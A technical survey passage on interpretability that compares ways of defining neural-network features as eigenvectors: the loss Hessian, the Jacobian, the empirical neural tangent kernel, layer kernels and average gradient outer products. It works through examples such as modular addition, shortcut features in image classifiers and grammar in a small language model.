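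Some evidence also suggests that top eigenvectors carry information that rescaling does not change. *Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision Boundary* (2023) reports that rescaling the weights of a two-layer ReLU classifier changed the eigenvalues but not the relationship between the top eigenvectors and the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the classifier switches from one answer to another. However, the test covered only one rescaling of a small network, and the cosine example shows that other changes of scale can alter the features completely.

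### Is an entry of the Jacobian a feature?

In the comments on the 2022 post, Becker-Kahn asked whether the post simply defined a feature as an entry of the Jacobian. Bushnaq replied that he meant the same thing by "feature" as Chris Olah, whose definition in *Zoom In* covers neurons and linear combinations of them.

The two definitions agree for the last layer. The two-neuron network outputs y = 2h₁ − h₂, so the derivatives with respect to its output weights are the activations h₁ and h₂. For earlier weights the definitions differ. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues show that the derivative with respect to an earlier weight is the activation that the weight multiplies, times the rate at which the final output changes with the next neuron's total input. For example, the weight 5 connects x₂ to the second neuron. On the input (1, 2), the activation is 2 and the rate is −1, so the derivative is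 −2. On (1, −1), the neuron is off, so the derivative is 0. As a function of the input, the derivative equals −x₂ when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, and this function isn't a weighted sum of activations in any one layer.

Bushnaq said the Jacobian shows what the network would look like if it were approximated as one big linear layer for very small changes in the parameters. He agreed that this couldn't be the right way to define features outside that narrow setting, and said the group planned to build orthogonal features one layer at a time instead. He called the calculation a hint, not a proof, that inner products over the data are the right way to measure whether features are independent.

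Becker-Kahn also objected that the example is unusually convenient because f is linear in its parameters. Its derivatives 1, x and cos x don't depend on Θ, but in most networks the derivatives do. Bushnaq answered that one evaluates the derivatives at the trained values of the parameters. If many layers build up an approximation to cos x and the last layer uses it, cos x will appear in the Jacobian as it does in the example.

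The Jacobian will also contain functions that the network doesn't compute. Suppose that the cosine term is Θ₂ cos(Θ₃x) and training has set both parameters to 1. The derivative with respect to Θ₂ is cos x, as Bushnaq said. The derivative with respect to Θ₃ is −x sin x, which describes how the output changes when the cosine is stretched or squeezed. The network never computes x sin x, but it is a column of the Jacobian and can therefore contribute to the eigenfeatures. Someone who wanted to know what the network computes, rather than how it would respond to further training, would have to separate the functions it computes from the others.

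### Several outputs and other losses

The post's derivation covers networks with a single output. Becker-Kahn pointed out that most networks have several, in which case the Hessian is

H = Σ J(x)ᵀC(x)J(x)

J(x) now has one row per output, and C(x) is the matrix of second derivatives of the error with respect to the outputs. For squared error, C(x) is a multiple of the identity matrix and the Hessian is still a sum of plain inner products. For other losses, neither may hold. Bushnaq asked whether any loss used in practice has off-diagonal entries in C(x), since a diagonal matrix would only give the features of some outputs more weight. Becker-Kahn agreed that the problem was less important than it had first seemed.

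The answer to Bushnaq's question is yes. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, gives C(x) nonzero off-diagonal terms whenever the outputs are scores that the network converts into probabilities. With two possible answers, each given a probability of 0.5, C(x) is [[0.25, −0.25], [−0.25, 0.25]]. Raising both scores equally doesn't affect the probabilities, so the loss has no curvature in that direction. Becker-Kahn's concession was still reasonable, because multiplying J(x) by the square root of C(x) lets one obtain inner products of reweighted features.

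The assumption of a perfect fit is harder to justify with cross-entropy. If a classifier gives the correct one of two answers a probability of 0.99, the first derivative of its error is −0.01 and the second is about 0.0099. Both shrink towards zero at the same rate as the probability approaches 1, so the part of the Hessian that the derivation drops need not be smaller than the part it keeps.

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues avoid this by replacing the training loss with a "behavioural loss", the average squared difference between the outputs of the network with altered parameters and those of the original network. The original network always fits its own outputs perfectly, even if training stopped early or many of its answers are wrong. The Hessian of this loss is therefore proportional to JᵀJ, and the definition of the features no longer depends on the correct answers.

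### What second derivatives leave out

A different objection comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies models in which many parameter settings produce the same function. A commenter on a later post, *Why I stopped being into basin broadness*, illustrated it with a loss that has one parameter, w, and equals w² or a higher even power of w. The second derivative at the minimum is 2 for w² but zero for the higher powers. A test based on the Hessian would therefore classify w as redundant for the higher powers, even though changing w raises the loss.

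The basins have quite different widths. A loss of w² stays below 0.0001 when w is within 0.01 of zero, a loss of w⁴ when w is within 0.1, and a loss of w⁶ when w is within about 0.22. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) uses this kind of scaling to measure complexity. As ε becomes very small, the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks in proportion to ε^λ, apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, which is 1/2 for w², 1/4 for w⁴ and 1/6 for w⁶.

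Doubling λ gives an effective number of parameters. If every parameter either contributes a squared term to the loss or has no effect, 2λ equals the number of parameters that have an effect, which is also the number of nonzero eigenvalues of the Hessian. More generally, *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (Muta and Imaizumi, 2026) proves that the number of nonzero eigenvalues is at most 2λ if the loss is sufficiently smooth.

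One of Muta and Imaizumi's test cases shows how the two can differ. A linear network with three inputs, two hidden units and ten outputs (26 weights) has to copy the first input to the first output and set the other outputs to zero. One hidden unit can do this alone. They compared three settings of the weights that all perform the task perfectly but differ in what the spare hidden unit is connected to.

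| Spare hidden unit | Nonzero eigenvalues | 2λ |
|---|---|---|
| Output weights only | 14 | 14 |
| Input weights only | 21 | 21 |
| No nonzero weights | 12 | 14 |

When the spare unit's weights are all zero, changing only its input weights or only its output weights doesn't affect the outputs. But changing both by a small amount t changes the outputs by about t² and the loss by about t⁴. This effect doesn't appear in the Hessian because the second derivatives of the loss with respect to these weights are zero.

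The table also shows a problem with counting features this way. All three networks compute exactly the same function, yet the Hessian gives them 14, 21 and 12 independent features. The count reflects what small changes to the weights could make the network do, including things it doesn't currently do.

In larger networks, it is hard even to decide which eigenvalues are zero. Muta and Imaizumi examined small networks with a smooth activation function and found that the eigenvalues declined gradually, with no clear gap between large and negligible ones. The number of large eigenvalues was roughly within the limit set by their estimates of 2λ. Results for ReLU networks, which aren't smooth enough for the theorem, did not clearly support it.

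A nonzero eigenvalue can also make little difference. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues give the example of a loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. If c is 0.01, the fourth-power term is larger once w exceeds 0.01, so the squared term matters most only for extremely small changes in w. They propose measuring λ at a chosen size of ε instead of letting ε shrink to zero, but nobody has settled how to choose that size.

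Lau and colleagues prove that λ stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of parameters, so it avoids the rescaling problem. But λ is a single number for the whole basin and doesn't identify any directions or functions, so it can't replace the eigenfeatures. The commenter on the later post thought the Hessian's directions were still worth studying, as long as researchers found a way to correct for what second derivatives leave out.

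### Using the Jacobian directly

*Why I stopped being into basin broadness* gives up on the Hessian for another reason. In H = JᵀCJ, the matrix C describes only how the error depends on the network's outputs, while J describes how those outputs depend on the weights, so one might as well study J without the loss. As Lin points out, the matrix of the neural tangent kernel, JJᵀ, multiplies the same two Jacobians in the opposite order.

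The same post tentatively suggests that J may be closely related to the network's activations. In a linear network with output w·x, each row of J is the input x. Similarly, in a deeper network, the entries in each row for the last-layer weights are the final hidden activations.

But the Jacobian can miss activations that matter. The post's simplest example is f(x) = abx with a and b both zero, where every derivative is zero. A more common case involves attention layers, the parts of a transformer that select which earlier words to use. When an attention layer puts almost all its weight on one word, small changes to the parameters barely affect the selection. The corresponding derivatives are therefore close to zero, even though the rest of the network may depend on which word the layer selected.

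## Features as eigenvectors of the neural tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how training a network on one input changes its output on another. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced it to study how wide networks train, and other researchers have since proposed treating its eigenvectors as features. As before, the feature map is the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters. For a network with one output, the kernel K(x, z) is the inner product of the gradients at x and z. Its matrix on a dataset is JJᵀ, where each row of J is the gradient at one input. If the loss is half the squared error, the eigenvectors of this matrix with nonzero eigenvalues are McDougall and colleagues' eigenfeatures, scaled to length 1.

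In the two-neuron network from earlier, the kernel is 17 for the input (1, −1) paired with itself and 5 for (1, −1) paired with (1, 2). The network outputs 6 on (1, −1). Suppose it should output 7. With a learning rate of 0.001, one step of gradient descent on this example raises the output on (1, −1) by about 0.017 and the output on (1, 2) by about 0.005.

### When the kernel stays fixed

In most networks the kernel changes during training, because the derivatives depend on the parameters. An exception is the network Θ₀ + Θ₁x + Θ₂ cos x, whose derivatives are always 1, x and cos x. If we train it with squared error, the error along each eigenvector shrinks independently of the others, in proportion to e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate, λ is the eigenvalue and t is the time. On the inputs −π/2, 0 and π/2, the largest eigenvalue is 4.935, for x, and the smallest is 0.586. When the error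 along x has fallen to 1% of its starting value, the error along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue is still 58% of its starting value.

Jacot and colleagues proved that the neural tangent kernel of a network with suitably scaled random starting weights approaches a limit as the hidden layers approach infinite width. This limit depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the starting weights. They also proved that, in the infinite-width limit, the kernel stays constant throughout training.

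The post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can’t Learn Features* argues that a network in this regime can't learn features, meaning neurons that come to represent things like curves, elements of grammar or cats. The output is the sum of many small contributions, so it can change substantially even if each neuron changes very little. Suppose the last hidden layer has 10,000 neurons and each output weight is about 0.01. If every activation changes by 0.01 in the helpful direction, the output changes by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. The wider the layer, the less each neuron has to change, and in the infinite-width limit the neurons don't change at all. A car detector would therefore already have to exist among the random starting neurons, which is very unlikely.

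A commenter objected that features may be combinations of neurons, and that tiny changes in many neurons could add up. The post's author agreed that some combinations do change, and Jacot and colleagues had also noted that the collective change is significant even as the individual changes vanish. But the kernel stays fixed, so the network can still combine only the functions it started with. The author had also claimed that such a network can't reuse what it has learned on a new task, but then allowed that it can, though only in a weak sense. If both tasks involve eyes, for instance, the eyes have to correlate with the output in the same way in both.

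Ordinary networks have finite width, and the fixed-kernel approximation gets worse as tasks get harder. An experiment described in the post compared trained finite-width networks with the solutions predicted from their kernels. The kernel solutions were about 0.5 percentage points less accurate on MNIST, a simple dataset of handwritten digits, but 13 points less accurate on the photographs in CIFAR and 18 points on a subset of ImageNet.

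### The kernel after training

Researchers also compute the kernel from the network's weights at the end of training, and call it the empirical NTK, or eNTK. Jacot and colleagues' proof doesn't cover this use, because the weights may have moved far from their initial values. Lin and others rely instead on the conjecture that the trained network's function is close to the result of kernel regression with the eNTK. Kernel regression predicts the answer for a new input as a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs, with weights chosen to make the predictions fit the training answers. The conjecture holds in some cases that researchers have checked, but nobody knows in general when it holds.

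The eNTK can reflect features the network has learned, because the kernel changes during training. Paccolat, Petrini and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Geometric compression of invariant manifolds in neural nets*, using random points whose labels depended on only one coordinate. They controlled how far the weights moved during training. When the weights barely moved, the kernel was equally sensitive to all the coordinates. When they moved a lot, the first layer became much more sensitive to the coordinate that determined the labels, and the kernel's top eigenvectors became more informative about the labels.

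The networks learned much better when the kernel adapted during training. With ten coordinates, the theory predicts that ten times as much training data cuts the error by a factor of about 2.3 if the kernel is fixed and about 4.8 if it adapts. Paccolat and colleagues also found that kernel regression worked better with the kernel from the end of training than with the one from the start, both on these points and for a 16-layer network trained on MNIST.

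In *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels*, Kaplan, Kotliar and Sengupta (2026) found a much larger gap. They trained a network to predict the temperature below which a material becomes superconducting, given only its chemical composition. The network's average error was 2.11 kelvins. The average error of kernel regression was 2.24 kelvins with the trained kernel and 21.7 kelvins with the untrained one.

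They also used the trained kernel to look for human categories. They sorted the materials into eight clusters using the kernel's leading directions, and only then looked at what each cluster contained. Several matched known families, such as the cuprates and the iron-based superconductors, but others were hard to label. The kernel also placed CeCoIn₅ close to YbRh₂Si₂. These compounds share no elements, but physicists class both as heavy-fermion materials, in which electrons behave as if they were far heavier than usual. The training data didn't include this category.

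### Turning an eigenvector into a function

An eigenvector of the kernel matrix gives one number for each input in the dataset. To use it as a feature, we also need its value on new inputs. If u is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, and the dataset contains x₁, x₂ and so on, then

s(x) = (1/λ) Σ uᵢ K(xᵢ, x)

gives a score for any input x. For an input in the dataset, the score equals the corresponding entry of u, because Ku = λu.

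For example, the network with the terms 1, x and cos x has the kernel K(x, z) = 1 + xz + cos x cos z. On the inputs −π/2, 0 and π/2, one eigenvector is (−0.707, 0, 0.707). The formula then gives s(x) = 0.45x, since the constant and cosine terms cancel. The score is 0.707 at π/2, which matches the eigenvector's entry for that input, and 0.45 at the new input 1.

In kernel regression, the network's output is a sum of such functions, each weighted by how strongly the training answers align with its eigenvector. But an eigenvector with a large eigenvalue can still barely distinguish one input from another. Jacot and colleagues computed the top three eigenvectors for a very wide network on 512 MNIST digits. The largest eigenvalue was about 42 times the next, but its eigenvector was nearly constant across the digits.

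For a stricter test of whether eNTK eigenvectors are features, Lin used networks whose features are known independently. Lin's paper first appeared in October 2025 and was revised in May 2026. Earlier versions included a test on the small networks of Elhage and colleagues, which store 50 features in fewer dimensions. Sorted from largest to smallest, the eigenvalues dropped sharply once their count reached the number of features the network could reconstruct, and again after the 50th. The eigenvectors also aligned with the individual features. This is possible despite superposition because the eigenvectors have an entry for each input rather than each neuron. Two features can have overlapping directions in the hidden layer and still be nearly perpendicular as lists of values over the data.

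However, the match depended on how Lin scaled the columns of the Jacobian. Some features had more importance in the training loss than others, and Lin tried several strengths of rescaling to compensate.

### How a small network adds

Lin's main test uses modular addition, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock. On a clock with p = 29 hours, 20 + 15 = 6, because 35 is 6 more than 29. The network receives two numbers, a and b, and scores each possible answer c from 0 to 28.

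Networks can learn to do this with waves. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) gives a formula for the weights of a network with one hidden layer, whose neurons square their inputs. A neuron with frequency k adds a cosine wave in a to a cosine wave in b and squares the result. If we write A = 2πka/29 + φ and B = 2πkb/29 + ψ, where φ and ψ are fixed offsets called phases, the neuron computes

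(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½ cos 2A + ½ cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B)

The useful term is cos(A + B), since it depends on a + b. The neuron's output weight for answer c is cos C, where C = 2πkc/29 + φ + ψ. Multiplying the two gives

cos(A + B) cos C = ½ cos(A + B − C) + ½ cos(A + B + C)

In A + B − C the phases cancel, which leaves 2πk(a + b − c)/29. Every other term still contains φ or ψ. If many neurons have the same frequency but different phases, these terms average to zero.

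The network then adds up the frequencies from 1 to 14. (Higher ones only repeat the same waves.) Apart from a constant factor, the score for c is

Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/29)

Every cosine is 1 for the correct answer, so the total is 14, while the total for each of the 28 wrong answers is −½. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) restates a theorem about networks with at least 4(p − 1) hidden neurons, which is 112 here. Any such network that maximises the margin between right and wrong answers must give each neuron a single frequency, make the phases match as above, and use every frequency at least once. In Gromov's experiments, the same weights also work approximately with other activation functions, though there is no proof of this.

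A transformer can use a similar method with fewer frequencies. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered one and described its method as rotation about a circle. They confirmed this by examining the weights and activations and by removing particular frequencies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that those transformers use three to eight frequencies, whereas networks with one hidden layer use all of them. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) describes the same final step, in which the network adds cosines that all peak at the correct answer.

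A few frequencies can be enough, because the correct answer only has to score higher than the others. With frequency 1 alone, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours on the clock score 0.977. With frequencies 1 and 12, weighted equally, the correct answer scores 2 and the highest-scoring wrong answer scores about 1.38.

These networks often learn the method late. At first they get the training examples right but fail on sums they haven't seen. Much later, their accuracy on new sums rises sharply, which researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the network's internal workings changed more gradually than its accuracy. The network first memorised the examples, then built up the wave-based method while still relying on memory, and finally removed the memorised part.

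### Two blocks of eigenvectors

Lin trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons on addition with p = 29. There are 29² = 841 pairs of inputs, so each eigenvector has 841 entries. After training, the eNTK had two blocks of 56 eigenvectors, with a sharp drop in the eigenvalues after each block.

The algorithm contains waves in a, b, a + b and a − b. Each family has a sine and a cosine at each of 14 frequencies, or 28 functions, so a block of 56 has room for exactly two families. Lin compared each block with each family using the sum of squared inner products described earlier, which would be 28 for a perfect match.

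The block with the larger eigenvalues scored 27.54 for the waves in a and only 0.13 for the waves in a + b. It also contained the waves in b, so we call it the input block. The other block scored 26.53 for the waves in a + b and 0.27 for the waves in a. It also contained the waves in a − b, so we call it the sum-and-difference block. Random vectors scored about 1.8, close to the 28 × 56 / 841 ≈ 1.9 expected by chance. With p = 19, 23 and 31, Lin again found two blocks, each of the predicted size, 4⌊p/2⌋.

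The individual eigenvectors did not match individual waves. Adding the same number to a in every example, or to b, leaves the dataset as a whole unchanged. Because of this symmetry, the eigenvalues within a block are almost equal, so the SVD can return any rotation of the waves. Lin recovered the waves with a rotation that sorts the directions in each block by how smoothly they vary as a or b increases by 1. Slow waves change less at each step than fast ones, so the sorting separates the frequencies.

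The overlap scores can't tell us whether waves or simple indicators such as "a is 7" are the right way to describe a block. The 28 waves in a span every function of a that averages to zero, so they span the same space as the 29 indicators for a, once we subtract each indicator's average. Lin's score would therefore be just as high if we described the input block with these indicators. Similarly, the waves in a + b span the same space as indicators such as "the answer is 6". We know that the network uses waves because researchers have analysed its weights.

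The waves in a − b are more surprising, because the answer doesn't depend on a − b. They appear because squaring cos A + cos B produces cos(A − B) as well as cos(A + B). The hidden neurons compute these waves, and the output weights cancel them. So the eNTK can give a high rank to something that the network computes but doesn't need for its answer.

In earlier versions of the paper, Lin also used the input block to try a method for finding out what an unknown eigenvector represents. The method starts from a random input and adjusts it to maximise the eigenvector's score. For a wave in b with frequency k, the adjusted input had k peaks, all in the part that encodes b. Someone who didn't know the algorithm could plausibly have recognised a wave from this. But Lin had already rotated the eigenvectors using the symmetry of the task, and in a less familiar network it might not be clear which rotation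 to use.

### Eigenvectors that exist before training

The input block existed before training started, when the network couldn't add at all. The sum-and-difference block became separate only at grokking, around epoch 90 (an epoch is one pass through the training data).

Lin attributes the input block to how the network's inputs are encoded. Each pair (a, b) is a vector of 0s and 1s, with one 1 for a and another for b, each in one of 29 positions. The part of the kernel that comes from the first layer's weights is multiplied by the inner product of the two inputs, which counts the 1s they share. For example, (3, 8) shares one with (3, 20) and none with (5, 9).

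If the kernel were exactly this count, the constant function would have eigenvalue 58, and every function of a alone or b alone that averages to zero would have eigenvalue 29. All the remaining eigenvectors would have eigenvalue 0. This gives 28 + 28 = 56 eigenvectors tied at 29, and they span the input block. We can therefore obtain the block from the way the inputs are encoded, without a trained network or even a task. The kernel before training doesn't depend on the labels, so a network about to learn multiplication or a table of random answers would have the same block.

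Lin suggests that one could perhaps have predicted from this that the network would use waves. The untrained kernel makes waves a natural choice, since the eigenvectors of a perfectly shift-symmetric kernel can always be waves. But *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that even though waves can represent modular addition, training doesn't have to find them. It also notes that theories which break the weights down into waves have to assume that waves are relevant to the task.

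The trained network does use functions of a and b in its first layer, so the input block isn't an error, but it also isn't evidence that the network has learned anything. A researcher who found a similar block in a network with an unknown algorithm might easily mistake it for something the network had learned. A simple safeguard is to compute the kernel before training as well. Kaplan and colleagues did something similar when they compared trained and untrained kernels.

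The sum-and-difference block does better on this test. Lin measured its alignment with the waves throughout training. The alignment was visible well before the onset of grokking, grew fastest near it, and kept improving afterwards. This fits Nanda and colleagues' account of a method that builds up gradually.

### Key frequencies in a transformer

Lin's transformer experiment is better evidence that the eigenvectors match waves in particular. The model had one layer and again added numbers with p = 29, but it used only a few of the 14 frequencies, and which ones depended on the random starting weights. In the run Lin examined most closely, it used frequencies 1 and 12. Lin identified these from the embedding (the weights that turn each number into a vector), without using the kernel.

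Four waves at two frequencies span only a small part of the functions of a, so indicators such as "a is 7" no longer fit as well as the waves do. Symmetry can't explain why these two frequencies appear, because the dataset is symmetric across all 14.

Lin computed a separate kernel for each set of weights because the layers' eigenvalues differed by orders of magnitude. For the attention weights and both sets of weights in the feed-forward layer, the top five eigenvectors scored between 3.86 and 3.90 out of 4 for waves of the form cos(2πka/29) + cos(2πkb/29) and the matching sines. For the unembedding, the final weights that produce the scores for each answer, the top five scored 3.97 for waves in a + b. Random vectors scored no more than 0.16. The order of the waves across the layers also fits the algorithm, which starts with waves in a and b and combines them into waves in a + b.

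Lin repeated the experiment with four other sets of starting weights and stopped each run after 4,000 epochs. The table gives the scores as percentages of a perfect match.

| Accuracy on new sums | Frequencies used | Attention weights: waves in a and b | Unembedding: waves in a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67.0% | 4 | 62.9% | 54.5% |
| 91.9% | 3 | 77.5% | 71.0% |
| 96.9% | 4 | 83.1% | 80.1% |
| 100% | 2 | 93.3% | 98.5% |

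The match was better in the runs that learned to add more accurately, but four runs are too few to establish a pattern. These runs generally lacked the sharp drops in the eigenvalues that marked off the blocks in the simpler network. Lin speculates that they hadn't finished training. Without such drops, someone who didn't already know the number of frequencies would have trouble deciding how many eigenvectors to examine.

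Because the unembedding is the last layer, the gradients with respect to its weights contain no information beyond the activations. The eigenvectors are therefore the same as the main patterns we would find by analyzing the activations directly.

### Shortcuts as top eigenfunctions

An imbalance in the data can shape the top eigenvectors too. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) defines a feature as an eigenfunction of the NTK, which is an eigenvector extended to all possible inputs. It uses this definition to study shortcuts, which are properties that predict the right answer in the training data but not in general. In the training images of the Waterbirds dataset, for example, 95% of waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of landbirds in front of land, so a network can classify most of these images correctly from the background alone.

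Their theory covers linear networks and data that fall into clusters. Suppose that the clusters' centres are at right angles and each is at a distance of 1 from the origin. The eigenvalue for a cluster that makes up a share π of the data is

λ = V + π

where V is the average variance within the clusters in each direction. If the network trains to the lowest squared error, the cluster's eigenfunction ends up with a weight of size π/(V + π).

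For example, suppose the shortcut works in two large clusters, one for each label, that each contain 47.5% of the data, and fails in two small clusters that each contain 2.5%. If V is 0.1, the eigenvalues are 0.575 and 0.125, so the network learns the eigenfunctions for the large clusters 4.6 times as fast as those for the small ones. The final weights are also larger for the large clusters, at 0.83 compared with 0.2. If V is only 0.001, the final weights are almost equal, at about 1.00 and 0.96. So the large clusters can keep their advantage after training only if the data within each cluster vary enough.

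One existing explanation for shortcuts is that training with cross-entropy pushes the network towards the largest possible margin. A strong penalty on the size of the outputs counteracts this, and Lim and colleagues prove that it makes the decision boundary approach the one learned with squared error. Shortcuts also affect networks trained with squared error, so large margins can't be their only cause.

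To test whether the theory carries over to images, Lim and colleagues split the outputs of small ReLU networks into eigenfunctions and mapped which pixels each one depended on. Earlier work had used the same decomposition to separate robust features from non-robust ones. In Waterbirds, the eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues depended mainly on the background. In a set of digits where a small patch in the corner usually indicated the label, they depended mainly on the patch. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise blonde hair, but these eigenfunctions depended mainly on the edges of the face or the background.

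They also tested ResNet-18, a larger image model, on Waterbirds and CelebA. For each set of labels, they measured its "availability", which is high if the labels align with the eigenvectors that have large eigenvalues. The shortcut labels had higher availability than the correct ones. However, the researchers had found the shortcut labels by looking at the network's predictions on test images and working out by hand which rule it seemed to follow. This makes the labels' alignment with the network's kernel less surprising than if they had been chosen in advance. A test with the patched digits avoids this problem. When the researchers enlarged the patch from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels, the availability of the patch label rose.

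A top eigenfunction can match a human concept, such as "water in the background", without matching the one that the labels describe. The eigenvalue also doesn't always reliably indicate influence. In the linear theory, moving a cluster's centre further from the origin raises its eigenvalue but can lower its final weight. Lim and colleagues also found that availability can fail to reveal a shortcut when a stronger one is present.

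### Grammar in a language model

The May 2026 version of Lin's paper extends the method to Gemma-3-270M, a small Google language model with 270 million parameters. Nobody knows the model's full algorithm, so Lin used grammar as the standard of comparison. He took 1,024 passages from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each passage breaks off partway through, and a program labelled it with the grammar of the next word. One passage ends with a boy who "leapt up and landed on the", and the next word is "stone", so the passage counts as a positive example for nouns.

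Lin took the top 25 eigenvectors of the kernel for each layer and measured how well each one separated the passages that had a given label from those that didn't. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen passage with the label scores higher than a randomly chosen passage without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For comparison, Lin did the same with the top 25 principal components of each layer's activations, which are the directions in which the activations vary most.

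The best eigenvector did better than the best principal component for all eight parts of speech, including nouns, verbs and pronouns, and for five of the six other grammatical properties, such as past tense and plural number. Lin repeated the test on three new random samples of passages, and the eigenvectors did better in 36 of 41 comparisons.

The advantage varied a lot. In one of the new samples, the eigenvectors scored 0.98 for infinitives and the principal components scored 0.89. For nouns, the scores were 0.97 and 0.93, and for punctuation they were equal to three decimal places. The best eigenvectors all came from the later layers (layer 11 onwards).

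Chance alone should produce scores above 0.5, because the model has 18 layers and Lin kept the best of 450 candidates for each property. If a property held for only 30 of the 1,024 passages, the minimum Lin required for properties such as tense and number, the best of 450 random lists of scores would typically reach about 0.67. All the scores in the three new samples were above 0.7. The best principal component for each property also came from 450 candidates, so the comparison between the methods is more informative than the scores themselves.

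The eigenvectors probably do better because the kernel reflects how activations affect the output. A principal component can describe a large variation in the activations that has little effect on the predicted next word, whereas the grammar of the next word should matter a great deal for predicting it.

But a high score for nouns doesn't show that the model has a feature for "noun". Almost all the example noun passages that Lin prints break off right after "the" or "her", so a direction that only detected such words could also score well. Lin describes the evidence as correlational and acknowledges that the model is small and the text simple. A stronger test would change the model along one of these directions and check whether it became more or less likely to produce a noun.

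## Features from a layer's kernel and from average gradients

Computing the neural tangent kernel requires the gradient of the output with respect to every weight. A kernel that compares inputs by the activations they produce at a single layer takes less compute. Another approach differentiates the output with respect to a layer's input, instead of its weights, and averages the results over the data. In both cases the features are directions in the space of a layer's activations.

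### The kernel of a layer

Any hidden layer can serve as a feature map, which maps each input to the layer's list of activations. The layer's kernel for two inputs is the inner product of their activations. *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025) defines this kernel for every hidden layer. In *Visualising Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Nam, Mingard and colleagues use the last hidden layer and define the network's features as the eigenfunctions of its kernel.

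To compute them, they put the activations for all the training inputs into a matrix and take its SVD. The k-th feature is then

eₖ(x) = uₖ·φ(x)/σₖ

where uₖ is a singular vector in activation space and σₖ is its singular value. Each feature is therefore a weighted sum of neurons, as in *Zoom In*. Because the uₖ are perpendicular, a layer can't have more of these features than it has neurons, even if it stores more in superposition.

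Nam and colleagues trained image classifiers and measured how many of these features the output depended on. Their effective number of features counts a feature fully if the output depends on it as much as on the others, and partly if the output depends on it less. Each task in the table has ten classes.

| Network | Dataset | Effective number of features |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, all layers trained | MNIST | 10.5 |
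| Same network, only the last layer trained | MNIST | 68.4 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 10.1 |
| Fully connected network | CIFAR-10 | 34.6 |

When all its layers could change, the convolutional network ended up with about one feature per class, though it fitted the training data perfectly either way. ResNet-18 was close to this after only five epochs. The pattern also held when the researchers trained ResNet-18 on 10, 20 and 100 classes from CIFAR-100.

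The fully connected network on CIFAR-10 is one exception. ResNet-18 also used more features when it was trained on only 1,000 images or with a low learning rate. VGG16, another image model, did too when it was trained on CIFAR-100 without batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales activations during training.

The pattern resembles neural collapse, in which long training brings the last-layer activations of all the training examples in a class to nearly the same point. An earlier paper, *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020), found as many outlying eigenvalues as classes. They stood out more in later layers and not at all in the earliest ones.

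### Do the eigenfunctions match the classes?

The eigenfunctions of a network with ten classes don't give us one feature for each class. In Nam and colleagues' experiments, the top eigenfunction was almost constant. In networks that used the minimum number of features, the other dominant eigenfunctions had nearly equal eigenvalues, so the SVD can return any rotation of them.

Suppose a network has collapsed perfectly onto three equally common classes: cats, dogs and trucks. Apart from the constant eigenfunction, one valid pair is "cats versus the rest", with the values (2, −1, −1), and "dogs versus trucks", with the values (0, 1, −1). Another is "trucks versus the rest" and "cats versus dogs". Most rotations of the pair have no simple description. We can recover the three classes from the span of the eigenfunctions, but no individual eigenfunction has to match a class.

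The number of dominant eigenfunctions is also a poor indicator of the concepts in the data. When Nam and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images with completely random labels, it still had about ten. Those features separate groups of images that have nothing in common except an arbitrary label. They also trained ResNet-18 to read MNIST digits by outputting a single number, such as 7 for a picture of a seven. It used only one feature besides the constant, although the images showed ten different digits. The number of features depended on how many independent outputs the network had to produce.

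This also limits how far the finding can extend to language models. A typical language model has far more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions in its last layer, so it can't have a separate eigenfunction for each token.

### Concepts finer than the labels

A network's last layer can retain finer distinctions than its training labels, even when those labels dominate its activations. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs and trained a network on the five coarse labels. The activations appeared to collapse into five groups, but the researchers could reconstruct the original ten classes by clustering the activations without using the labels.

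The information was in the small variation that remained within each group. To see how an eigenvalue ranking could hide it, imagine a layer with activations

h = s·a + 0.1·t·b

where a and b are perpendicular directions of length 1. Let s be 1 for animals and −1 for vehicles, and let t be 1 for cats, −1 for dogs and 0 for vehicles. If half the pictures show animals, split equally between cats and dogs, the eigenvalue for "animal versus vehicle" is 1 and the eigenvalue for "cat versus dog" is 0.005. Anyone who kept only the dominant eigenfunction would throw away a distinction that the layer represents perfectly.

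The network may not use this distinction, though. If it was trained to tell animals from vehicles, its output doesn't have to depend on b. The visible difference between cats and dogs may remain only because nothing in training removed it. So a concept can be present even when the eigenvalue is small, and clustering can find a concept that the network doesn't use.

### The average gradient outer product

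Gradients address the question of use more directly, since they measure how the output responds to changes in a layer's input. The average gradient outer product, or AGOP, combines the gradients from many examples into one matrix:

G = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

Here xᵢ is the layer's input on example i, and ∇f(xᵢ) is the column of derivatives of the network's output with respect to that input. For a network with several outputs, the average is over JᵀJ, where J is the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the layer's input.

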